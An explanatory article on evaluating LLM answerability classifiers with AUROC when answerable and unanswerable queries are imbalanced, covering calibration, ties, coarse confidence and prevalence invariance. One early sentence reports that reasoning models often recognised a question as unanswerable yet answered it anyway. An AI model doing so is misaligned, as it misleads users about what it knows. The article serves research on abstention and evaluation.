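# Using AUROC to evaluate a classifier when answerable and unanswerable queries are imbalanced

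## Answerability classifiers and how their mistakes are counted

A large language model will answer almost any question, including ones that have no answer and ones it will get wrong. Researchers who want to prevent this study abstention, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as the refusal to answer a query. An answerability classifier is the part of the system that decides when to abstain. Researchers usually evaluate these classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The common argument for AUROC is that it copes with imbalance, since query collections often contain far more answerable queries than unanswerable ones, or the reverse.

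A detector gives each query a score that is higher when the query looks more likely to be unanswerable. If the score is at or above a threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise, the language model answers as usual.

Detectors compute their scores in different ways. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" on whether it can answer the query accurately, and reads off the probability of "Yes" before the model has written anything. A low probability then counts as a high score. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) averages the model's internal activations over answerable examples and over unanswerable ones, subtracts the first average from the second, and measures how far a new query's activations point along the difference. *Towards Fully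 Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network, called a "probe", to predict from the activations whether the model's answer will be right. The choice of method hardly matters for evaluation, because the evaluator always works from a list of queries with one score each.

A separate detector is useful because models do not reliably act on the information they contain about whether a question is answerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often showed signs of recognising that a question was unanswerable but answered it anyway.

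### Two senses of "unanswerable"

Some queries have no answer that anyone could support. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. The missing context makes the query intrinsically unanswerable, so a better model would not help. Queries that rest on a false premise or ask something nobody knows are also intrinsically unanswerable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) manually reviewed 100 unanswerable questions from their SelfAware dataset and found open scientific disputes, speculation about the future, matters of taste, problems with too many variables and philosophical puzzles.

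Other queries have a correct answer that a particular model fails to give. For example, the NBA added the three-point line in 1979, so "When did the NBA add the three-point line?" is answerable only for a model that outputs 1979. This is model-relative answerability. Chen and colleagues define a query as answerable if the model gets it right under greedy decoding, which means picking the most probable next token at every step.

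*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the distinction formally. For a piece of knowledge *k*, *Q* is the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. If *Q* is empty, nobody has the knowledge and it is "model-agnostic unknown". If *Q* is not empty but the model assigns every correct answer in it a probability below some cut-off ε, the knowledge is "model-specific unknown".

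The same question can count as answerable or unanswerable, depending on whether the answer has to come from a given passage. Lavi and colleagues' test data pairs the NBA question with a passage about a professional soccer league that also used a three-point line. Their task is to decide whether the passage contains the answer, so they label the query unanswerable, even though a model that learned the 1979 date in training could answer it correctly.

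The choice of sense affects which detectors look good. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, sorted SelfAware questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer, and compared two scores across these groups. One score was based on low confidence in the answers of the small model Gemma 2 2B, with higher values meaning a question was more likely unanswerable. It averaged −0.77 standard units for correctly answered questions, 0.23 for wrongly answered ones and 0.05 for questions with no answer, so it barely separated the last two groups.

 

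Wagner trained a score on internal activations to detect unanswerability. It gave −0.90, −0.86 and 0.90 for the same three groups, separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones but barely distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Wagner cautions that much of the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions reflects wording, because the two kinds of question in SelfAware come from different sources.

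### The four outcomes

Once the evaluator has settled on a sense and labelled the queries, each query falls into one of four cells.

| | System abstains | System answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable query | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Answerable query | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

With *N* for the total number of queries, the usual rates are:

- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unanswerable queries on which the system abstains.
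- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of answerable queries on which it abstains.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable queries.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / *N*, the share of all decisions that are right.
- Prevalence: π = (TP + FN) / *N*, the share of all queries that are unanswerable.

TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table. Precision and accuracy combine counts from both rows, so they depend on how many queries are in each row.

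The names of the error rates and the choice of positive class vary between papers. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical reasoning, uses "over-commitment rate" for 1 − TPR and "over-abstention rate" for FPR. *Twin Worlds* (2026) treats answerable as the positive class, so an abstention on an unanswerable query is a true negative.

Recall is normally another word for TPR, but the formula for "abstention recall" in Wen and colleagues' survey also includes wrong answers to answerable queries in the denominator. If a system abstains on 15 of 20 unanswerable queries and gives wrong answers to 30 answerable ones, its TPR is 15/20, or 75%, but its abstention recall is 15/(15 + 5 + 30), or 30%. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses the wider formula and points out the difference. The wider denominator is defensible if a wrong answer also counts as a missed chance to abstain,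 but it combines the two senses of answerability in one number.

### Why accuracy misleads

If 50 out of 1,000 queries are unanswerable, a system that never abstains is right about the other 950. Its accuracy is 95%, but its TPR is zero because it identifies none of the unanswerable queries.

Suppose the system now has a detector that catches 40 of the 50 unanswerable queries but also causes 60 needless abstentions. TPR rises to 80% and FPR is about 6%, which many users would accept. Accuracy falls to (40 + 890)/1,000, or 93%, so an evaluator who ranked the two systems by accuracy would prefer the one with no detector.

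A line of algebra shows why. The number of true negatives is the number of answerable queries minus the false positives, so

accuracy = (1 − π) + (TP − FP) / *N*.

The first term is the score of a system that never abstains. A detector improves on that score only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, meaning its precision exceeds one half. This condition is hard to meet when unanswerable queries are rare, and it doesn't account for how much worse one kind of mistake may be than the other.

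The same problem arises when most queries are unanswerable, as often happens with model-relative labels on hard questions. Ni and colleagues tested their probe on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Llama 2 7B answered 19.93% of them correctly. The version of the probe that reads the activations before the model starts its answer classified 79.69% of the questions correctly, slightly below the 80.07% that abstaining every time would have scored.

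Such a probe can still have learned something. For Llama 3 8B on the same questions, Ni and colleagues also report how often the probe was overconfident and how often it was too cautious, which is enough to reconstruct the outcome table. Out of every 100 questions, 78.4 were unanswerable for the model, and the probe would have abstained on 65.0 of those. It would also have abstained on 8.1 of the 21.6 answerable ones. Its TPR was therefore 83% and its FPR 37%, so it did separate the two classes, though imperfectly. Its accuracy was 78.6%, only 0.2 points higher than abstaining every time.

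### The case for AUROC

AUROC is meant to measure directly how well the scores separate unanswerable queries from answerable ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable query scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5 on average.

*GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a detector built on the model's gradients. It reports AUROC alongside accuracy and describes AUROC as "insensitive to the class imbalance". In an appendix, it adds that AUROC does not depend on a threshold and that imbalance between answerable and unanswerable queries is common in this kind of evaluation.

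In their results, accuracy and AUROC disagree about one of the baselines, Ni and colleagues' pre-generation probe, which they call Align-P. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using labels based on repeated sampling of the model's answers. Align-P had the highest accuracy in that comparison, 0.759, but its AUROC was 0.506, about what random ranking would give. The gap was much the same with Qwen2.5 7B (accuracy 0.755, AUROC 0.476) and Gemma 2 9B (accuracy 0.782, AUROC 0.534).

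A measure taken at a fixed threshold can therefore disagree badly with a measure of ranking. Class imbalance is an obvious possible explanation. If 24% of the questions were unanswerable, a detector with random scores and a threshold too high to trigger any abstention would produce almost exactly the Llama figures. But Wang and colleagues do not report the class shares, and the two figures alone are not enough to show whether imbalance is the cause.

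Accuracy and AUROC constrain the class shares very little. Every unanswerable query on which the system abstains scores higher than every answerable query that it answers, so AUROC must be at least TPR × (1 − FPR). For a given accuracy, that product is smallest when all the mistakes fall in the smaller class. The smaller class therefore makes up at most (1 − accuracy)/(1 − AUROC) of the queries, assuming both figures come from the same scores. For Align-P on Llama, this limit is 0.241/0.494, or about 49%. The figures rule out an exactly even split but allow a nearly even one, though that would require an unusual distribution in which about half the unanswerable queries score above all the answerable ones and the rest score below them.

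The probe may not be inherently this poor on MMLU. In Ni and colleagues' own experiment with Llama 3 8B, it would have abstained on 56% of the MMLU questions the model got wrong and 19% of those it got right. The model version and the labelling differ, so this does not contradict the later result, but it suggests that something in the set-up contributed to the poor performance.

AUROC can also be higher than accuracy. In the same MMLU comparison, Chen and colleagues' score, built from the probability of "Yes", had an accuracy of 0.504 and an AUROC of 0.651 for Llama 3.1 8B. The score's ranking is informative, but a misplaced threshold could still make its accuracy low.

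Wang and colleagues' reason for using AUROC is common. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026), on legal classification, cites AUROC's robustness to imbalance and its independence from the threshold. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) calls AUROC unaffected by a test set with three wrong answers for every right one. *RadSight* (2026), on radiology images, treats AUROC as robust to imbalance because it needs no threshold. That doesn't follow, because a measure can take in every threshold and still change with the mix of classes.

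An evaluator with 50 unanswerable queries and 950 answerable ones may well be right to prefer AUROC to accuracy, since AUROC holds steady when the class mix changes. But that stability doesn't guarantee that 50 queries are enough to measure AUROC well, or that AUROC predicts how the system will behave at the threshold it ends up using.

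## Computing AUROC from a set of scores

An evaluator computes AUROC from each query's score and label. Suppose three of ten queries are unanswerable, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the other seven are answerable, with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

### Drawing the curve

When the threshold is above 0.9, the system never abstains, so TPR and FPR are both zero. As the threshold falls, the system starts abstaining on each query whose score it reaches. Each unanswerable query raises TPR by 1/3, and each answerable query raises FPR by 1/7.

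| Threshold | Query at that score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | unanswerable | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | answerable | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 0.7 | unanswerable | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 0.6 | answerable | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| 0.5 | answerable | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| 0.4 | unanswerable | 1 | 3/7 |
| 0.3 | answerable | 1 | 4/7 |
| 0.2 | two answerable | 1 | 6/7 |
| 0.1 | answerable | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots these points with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, climbs to 1/3, runs right to 1/7, climbs to 2/3, runs right to 3/7, climbs to 1 and then runs right to 1.

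The area under this staircase consists of three rectangles. The first is 1/7 wide and 1/3 high, the second 2/7 wide and 2/3 high, and the last 4/7 wide and 1 high. Their areas are 1/21, 4/21 and 12/21, so AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

Only the order of the scores affects this result. If the top score were 0.81 instead of 0.9, the rates in every row of the table would stay the same. A detector can therefore output probabilities, distances or unbounded numbers, and any rescaling that keeps the order gives the same AUROC.

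### Why the area is a count of pairs

Comparing every unanswerable query with every answerable one gives the same number. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. The unanswerable query at 0.9 outscores all seven answerable queries, the one at 0.7 outscores six, and the one at 0.4 outscores four, so 17 of the 21 pairs are in the right order.

To see that the two methods always agree, let there be *m* unanswerable and *n* answerable queries. Pick any score *s*. Suppose that *u* unanswerable and *a* answerable queries score exactly *s*, and that *h* unanswerable queries score higher. When the threshold drops to *s*, the curve moves right by *a*/*n* and rises from *h*/*m* to (*h* + *u*)/*m*. Join the two points with a straight line. The strip underneath has width *a*/*n* and average height (*h* + *u*/2)/*m*, so its area is

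(*ah* + *au*/2) / (*mn*).

Here *ah* is the number of pairs in which the answerable query scores *s* and the unanswerable one scores higher, and *au* is the number of pairs that tie at *s*. Adding up the strips for all values of *s* takes in every pair that is in the right order or tied, each exactly once. Hence

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (*mn*).

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, proves the continuous version with an integral. If the threshold is the score of an answerable query, TPR is the chance that a random unanswerable query scores at least as high. The area under the curve is the average of that TPR over all the answerable queries.

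ROC curves come from wartime radar work and the signal detection theory that followed. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, credit Green and Swets with the pairwise interpretation of the area under the curve. In Green and Swets' setting, an observer gets two stimuli, one pure noise and one containing a signal, and must pick the one with the signal. The area is the probability of a correct choice, whatever the shape of the two score distributions. Hanley and McNeil explained this to radiologists, and Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, examined the area as a performance measure for machine learning algorithms.

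### Computing it by sorting

Comparing all pairs gets slow on large test sets, and there is a shortcut. Rank all the queries from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest, and give tied queries the average of the ranks they occupy. If *R* is the sum of the unanswerable queries' ranks, then

AUROC = (*R* − *m*(*m* + 1)/2) / (*mn*).

In the example, the unanswerable queries have ranks 5, 8 and 10, so *R* is 23. Subtracting 3 × 4/2 = 6 leaves 17, and dividing by 21 gives the same answer as before.

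The formula works because, without ties, a query's rank is one more than the number of queries that score below it. For each unanswerable query, the sum of the unanswerable queries' ranks therefore counts the answerable queries below it, but also the query itself and any unanswerable queries below it. These extra counts always total 1 + 2 + … + *m*, which the formula subtracts. Average ranks handle ties by adding half a point for each one. The numerator is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Hanley and McNeil credit Bamber with noticing this connection, which also provides a standard error for AUROC.

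### Reading the result

An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates the classes without a mistake. An AUROC of 0 means that the scores put every pair of one answerable and one unanswerable query in the wrong order, so reversing the sign of the scores would give an AUROC of 1.

A value of 0.5 is harder to interpret. A detector that gives every query the same score gets exactly 0.5, because every pair ties. Random scores average 0.5 but rarely equal it. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports an average of 0.482 over four datasets for random confidences, which served as a baseline in a test of how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. An informative score can also get 0.5 if half the unanswerable queries are at the top of the ranking and half at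 the bottom, even though a rule that abstained at both extremes would then make no mistakes.

AUROC values below 0.5 do occur in practice. Wang and colleagues tested a baseline that measures how consistently a model answers when sampled repeatedly, and its AUROC on the maths word problems of GSM8K was 0.423. Reversing the score would give 0.577, but the direction must be chosen before the evaluator sees the test labels, because choosing it afterwards fits the detector to the test set.

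Switching the positive class doesn't change AUROC if the score is reversed to match. Suppose another evaluator treats answerable queries as positive and replaces each score with a confidence equal to 1 minus the score. The unanswerable query at 0.9 and the answerable one at 0.8 now have confidences of 0.1 and 0.2, so the answerable query correctly ranks higher. The same pairs are in the right order as before, and AUROC remains 17/21. Wang and colleagues use this convention, so their AUROC figures need no conversion. However, each point (FPR, TPR) on the curve moves to (1 − TPR, 1 − FPR), its reflection across the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

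Switching the positive class or reversing the scores, but not both, changes the AUROC from 17/21 to 4/21. A surprisingly low AUROC is a good reason to check for this mistake.

### Ties

In the example, the tie between the two answerable queries that score 0.2 doesn't affect the AUROC, because only ties between an answerable and an unanswerable query matter. When many queries share a score, how ties are handled can change the AUROC a lot.

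In Hanley and McNeil's data, the treatment of ties changes the AUROC by up to 0.10. A radiologist rated 109 CT scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the 2,958 abnormal–normal pairs, 2,487 were in the right order and 310 were tied. Giving ties no credit produces an AUROC of 0.841, full credit produces 0.946, and the standard half credit produces 0.893.

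Half credit is what a detector would score on average for a tied pair if it broke ties at random. Tom Fawcett's 2006 introduction to ROC analysis argues similarly that the curve should show expected performance, which is the average of the most pessimistic and most optimistic orderings of the tied cases. If ties received no credit, a detector that gave every query the same score would get an AUROC of 0, the same as one that ranked every pair backwards.

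Most software gives half credit for ties, but not all. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, ran one small dataset through several packages. Four R packages, Python's scikit-learn, SAS and Stata's roctab command all gave half credit and returned 0.604. Stata's rocreg command gave no credit and returned 0.364. Merdjanovska and colleagues cite Muschelli as saying that AUROC uses stepwise interpolation by default, which amounts to no credit, but Muschelli's tests show the opposite. An evaluator whose scores include many ties should check the software on a few queries whose AUROC is easy to work out by hand.

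### Detectors that only answer or abstain

Some detectors don't produce a graded score. Judge, one of Wang and colleagues' baselines, prompts the model to give a short answer if it is sure and to reply "Unknown" if it isn't. This amounts to a score of 1 for "Unknown" and 0 for anything else.

The ROC curve of such a detector has one point between the two corners. Straight lines join (0, 0) to (FPR, TPR) and that point to (1, 1). The area underneath is a triangle plus a trapezium:

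½ × FPR × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR) × (TPR + 1) = (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2.

This is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unanswerable queries on which the system abstains and the share of answerable queries that it answers. In Muschelli's dataset, the test flagged 50 of 85 positive cases (0.588) and did not flag 52 of 84 negative ones (0.619). The average is 0.604, the value that most of the software reports.

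A yes/no detector has an AUROC, but comparing it with the AUROC of a graded score can mislead. If an evaluator records only the ten-query detector's decisions at a threshold of 0.7, TPR is 2/3 and FPR is 1/7, so the area is 16/21, or 0.76. The area is 0.62 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.79 at 0.4. The original scores gave 0.81, so the same detector looks worse at all three thresholds when only its decisions are recorded.

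The difference comes from pairs whose two queries fall on the same side of the threshold. At 0.7, 12 of the 21 pairs have the unanswerable query above the threshold and the answerable one below it, and one pair is reversed. The other eight pairs have both queries on the same side. A yes/no detector ties on those eight and gets half a point for each, or four points. The graded scores order five of the eight correctly, so their total is 17 points instead of 16. A graded score improves on its yes/no version exactly when it orders these same-side pairs better than chance.

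If an evaluator knows only one TPR and FPR for a graded detector, the pairs with both scores on the same side of the threshold could all be ranked correctly or all incorrectly. Sameni derives the resulting limits on AUROC, which are 0.60 and 0.95 for a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.25. The AUROC computed from the yes/no answers alone, 0.775, is exactly halfway between them.

Wang and colleagues report no AUROC for Judge, which avoids the unfair comparison but leaves readers with only its accuracy. Muschelli suggests comparing the yes/no detector's two rates with those of the graded detector at its best threshold. Plotting the yes/no detector as a single point on the graded detector's ROC chart is even more direct. If the point lies below the curve, the graded detector can catch more unanswerable queries at the same FPR.

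This can make comparisons of AUROC misleading. A yes/no detector that abstained on all three unanswerable queries and on three of the seven answerable ones would have an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.81 for the graded detector. But its point lies on the graded detector's curve, so a user who wanted that trade-off would have no reason to prefer either detector.

### Coarse verbal confidence

When a language model states its confidence as a number, it often uses so few values that the score is close to a yes/no answer. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to state its confidence as a percentage. The model used eight different values across the whole dataset and gave exactly 95% for more than half its answers.

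Such ties don't necessarily produce a low AUROC. The table gives the researchers' AUROC averages over four classification datasets and the share of queries that received one of the five most common values.

| Source of the confidence | Share in five commonest values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 100% | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.661 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 93% | 0.689 |
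| Stated confidence, weighted by token probabilities | 1% | 0.670 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0% | 0.623 |

One of the coarsest scores has the highest AUROC, and the score with the least concentration ranks second to last. Weighting the stated digits by the model's probabilities for them raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630 on every dataset, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. This small gain is expected because AUROC already counts each tied pair as half a point, so breaking ties helps only to the extent that the new order is better than chance.

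*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which seven small models answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher. AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones still ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B. Cacioli attributes this to the few answers with lower confidence.

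A made-up case shows how that can happen. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and gives 100% confidence on all but 110 answers, 75 wrong and 35 right, where it gives 80%. At the only useful threshold, TPR is 25% and FPR is 5%, so AUROC is 0.60. The score is the same for 890 questions, though a reader might take that AUROC for a weak signal spread over all 1,000. The system can abstain on the other 110 questions, on all 1,000, or on none. Cacioli concludes that a deployed system cannot act on a signal that is the same for 97% of inputs. That seems slightly too strong, since the system could still abstain on the remaining 3%, but no threshold would let it catch more wrong answers without abstaining every time.

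Even with eight values, the gaps between thresholds can force a system to reject many more inputs to reach a target accuracy. With Qwen3 32B's stated confidence on SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of the sentences gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% meant moving to the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%. With the weighted version of the same confidence, rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

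## Why class proportions and the threshold do not affect AUROC

The ten-query example gave an AUROC of 17/21 with three unanswerable queries and seven answerable ones. Seventy answerable queries would have given the same AUROC if their scores had the same distribution as the original seven.

### Why prevalence drops out

At any threshold, TPR depends only on the distribution of scores among unanswerable queries, and FPR only on the distribution among answerable ones. These class-conditional distributions do not change when one class becomes more common, so each threshold still gives the same point on the ROC curve, and the area under the curve stays the same.

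The integral form makes this explicit. For scores without ties, Sameni gives

AUROC = ∫ *f*ᵤ(*x*) *F*ₐ(*x*) d*x*,

where *f*ᵤ(*x*) is the density of unanswerable queries at score *x* and *F*ₐ(*x*) is the share of answerable queries that score below *x*. Ties add half the chance that a random unanswerable query and a random answerable one have equal scores, which depends on the same two distributions. The prevalence π appears nowhere.

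AUROC was calculated earlier by averaging TPR over the answerable queries. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that it also equals 1 minus the average FPR with the threshold set at each unanswerable query's score. In the example, those FPRs are 0, 1/7 and 3/7. Their average is 4/21, so AUROC is 17/21.

Precision and accuracy do contain π:

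precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR),

accuracy = π TPR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR).

### Copying the answerable queries

Suppose the evaluator lists every answerable query ten times, so that the test set has 70 answerable queries and still three unanswerable ones. The table compares this test set with the original, using a threshold of 0.65 for the measures that need one.

| | Answerable queries listed once | Listed ten times |
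|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3/10 = 30% | 3/73, about 4% |
| TPR | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| FPR | 1/7 | 10/70 = 1/7 |
| Pairs in the right order | 17 of 21 | 170 of 210 |
| AUROC | 17/21 | 17/21 |
| Precision | 2/3 | 2/12 = 1/6 |
| Accuracy | 8/10 = 0.80 | 62/73, about 0.85 |

The higher accuracy does not mean the detector is better. A system that never abstained would have an accuracy of 0.70 on the original set and 0.96 on the enlarged one, so the detector is ten percentage points more accurate than that system on the original set but eleven points less accurate on the enlarged one.

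Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) ran a larger version of this test in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated datasets of 10,000 cases with one, nine or 99 negatives for each positive. Negative scores came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Positive scores came from the same distribution shifted up by 0.5, 1 or 1.5, to represent a poor, middling or good classifier. The integral gives these classifiers AUROCs of 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86 whatever the class ratio. In 1,000 runs of each combination of classifier and ratio, the median AUROC for each classifier stayed constant across the ratios. In a related simulation, the same point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99.

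### Why no threshold is needed

AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold that the system will use, because the area is computed over all thresholds. This property is separate from not depending on prevalence, and a measure can have one without the other. For example, TPR at a threshold of 0.65 doesn't depend on prevalence, but choosing another threshold can change it. The area under the precision-recall curve changes with prevalence even though it covers all thresholds.

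For the same reason, a rescaling that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. If *g* is strictly increasing, a query scores at least *t* exactly when its transformed score is at least *g*(*t*), so the curve has the same points. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, treat a score as a way to order cases, not necessarily as a calibrated probability. Tuning the threshold changes the decisions but not the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect AUROC either.

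AUROC therefore carries no information about calibration. If we read the ten scores in the example as probabilities, the expected number of unanswerable queries is their sum, 4.7, but the actual number is three. Squaring every score lowers the sum to 2.9, much closer to the actual number, and AUROC remains 17/21. A sum that is about right at one prevalence can be far off at another. On the test set with 70 answerable queries, the squared scores add up to 15.8, though there are still only three unanswerable queries.

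Bayes' rule explains why the ranking can survive a change that ruins the probabilities. Take the likelihood ratio of a query, which is how many times more common such a query is among unanswerable queries than among answerable ones. The odds that the query is unanswerable are

likelihood ratio × π/(1 − π).

A query with a likelihood ratio of 3 has a 56% probability of being unanswerable when prevalence is 30%, but an 11% probability when prevalence is 3/73. The factor π/(1 − π) is the same for every query, so a query with a higher likelihood ratio has a higher probability at any prevalence. Ma and colleagues show that, for continuous scores, ranking by likelihood ratio gives the highest possible AUROC. This ranking is the same whether unanswerable queries are rare or common, as long as the two class-conditional distributions do not change.

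### The condition

Two sets of queries have the same ROC curve, and therefore the same AUROC, if the score distribution within each class is the same in both sets, even if the prevalence of unanswerable queries differs. AUROC can still change when prevalence does, because whatever made unanswerable queries rarer may also have changed the scores within a class.

In the ten-query example, suppose that instead of copying the answerable queries, the evaluator adds 63 new ones that are so obviously answerable that they all score 0.05. The class counts are again 3 and 70. But each unanswerable query scores higher than all 63 new ones, so 206 of the 210 pairs are in the right order. AUROC rises to 0.98, even though the detector and its ranking of the original ten queries have not changed.

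Richardson and colleagues found the same contrast with real data, using a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. AUROC did not change when they added or removed negatives at random, but it did when they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative. They argue that the change reflects an easier problem, not the imbalance itself. They are right, but an evaluator who sees only the class counts and the AUROC can't tell the two cases apart.

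### The 2005 exchange

An exchange in the journal *Machine Learning* addressed how often the condition holds in practice. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on ROC curves to predict performance under new class proportions. They argued that the prediction could fail if the class depends causally on the attributes that describe each case, or if it contains causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates.

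Their example of causal dependence was a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no prior commitments. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a classifier predicts golf on every pleasant day, half of all days are pleasant, and the golfer is free on half of all days, regardless of the weather. Out of 100 days, the golfer plays on 25. The classifier gets all of those right, but it also predicts golf on the 25 pleasant days when the golfer is busy. Its FPR is 25/75, or 1/3, and its AUROC, by the formula for yes/no detectors, is 0.83.

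Suppose the golfer now plays on 40 days out of 100. If this is because the weather is better, with 80 pleasant days, the classifier wrongly predicts golf on 40 of the 60 days without golf, and AUROC drops to 0.67. If the weather is as before but the golfer is free on 80 days, the classifier wrongly predicts golf on only 10 of the 60 days without golf, and AUROC rises to 0.92. The class proportions change by the same amount in both cases, but AUROC moves in opposite directions.

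Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted that TPR and FPR are unlikely to stay constant when the attributes determine the class, but objected that in many domains the class determines the attributes. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. During an epidemic more people are infected, but unless the organism mutates, the infected have the same symptoms in the same proportions as before. Similarly, an ageing heating element on a production line for fluorescent tubes fails more often, but the defective tubes look the same as earlier defective tubes. In such cases the class proportions change but the distributions within the classes don't, so the ROC curve still applies.

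They also conceded Webb and Ting's point that this direction of causation isn't enough, because the mix of subclasses within a class can change. In mobile phone fraud, legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and each group behaves differently. If one group grows faster than the others, the behaviour of legitimate customers as a whole changes, and TPR and FPR may change with it.

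The two sides largely agreed about when the ROC curve still applies if class proportions change, but disagreed about how much the exceptions matter. Fawcett and Flach thought it impossible to say which direction of causation is more common in machine learning. An evaluator has to determine which direction applies to the queries being evaluated.

### What changes when users ask different questions

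Consider a chatbot that gets two kinds of unanswerable query in equal numbers: questions with missing context, which its detector separates from answerable queries with an AUROC of 0.95, and questions with a false premise, for which the figure is 0.65. Each kind supplies half the pairs, so the overall AUROC is 0.80. If users start asking half as many of both kinds, prevalence falls and AUROC is still 0.80. If nine tenths of the missing-context questions disappear and the false-premise questions keep coming, prevalence also falls, but AUROC drops to 0.68. (Mixing different tasks in one test set raises related problems.)

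Model-relative answerability is closer to the golf example, because a question's difficulty helps determine whether the model gets it right. When users ask harder questions, the model fails more often, which raises prevalence. But the questions it still answers correctly are probably harder too, and a detector based on confidence would tend to give them higher scores than it gave the easy ones. The score distribution within the answerable class then changes as well.

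Replacing the language model can also break the condition, even if users ask the same questions. Suppose a new model can answer one of the three unanswerable queries in the ten-query example, and all the scores stay the same. Prevalence falls from 30% to 20% whichever query it is. If the query scored 0.9, it becomes a high-scoring answerable query and AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.63. If it scored 0.4, AUROC rises to 0.94.

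Changing the labelling rule has a similar effect. Some evaluators sample several answers to each question and call it unanswerable if the model is wrong often enough. A stricter cut-off leaves fewer unanswerable queries, but the model does worst on those that remain, so a good detector should pick them out more easily. Richardson and colleagues identified this mechanism in an earlier simulation by Cook and Ramadas, which defined positives as the top few per cent on a continuous scale. AUROC rose as positives became rarer, because the remaining positives were more extreme.

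### Balancing a test set

Changing the class proportions by random sampling within each class is much safer. Selection then depends only on the label and chance, so the distribution within each class stays the same on average. This holds whether the attributes cause the class or the reverse.

Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005) prove in *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* that the expected value of the sample AUROC is the true AUROC for any number *m* of unanswerable queries and *n* of answerable ones, if each group is drawn at random from its class. This is because the sample AUROC is the average over all *mn* pairs of one unanswerable and one answerable query. Each pair has the same chance of being in the right order, counting a tie as half, and that chance is the true AUROC.

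Someone with 50 unanswerable queries and 950 answerable ones can thus keep a random 50 of the answerable queries without biasing AUROC. This is useful when each query is expensive to run or label. It doesn't help if all 1,000 scores are already available, because AUROC doesn't need balanced classes and discarding data makes the estimate noisier. In the ten-query example, there are 35 ways to keep three of the seven answerable queries. The resulting AUROCs average 17/21, but individual values range from 0.56 to 1.

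The sampling has to be random. If an evaluator balances the classes by keeping the clearest answerable queries, or those most similar to the unanswerable ones, the score distribution changes, and so does the expected AUROC.

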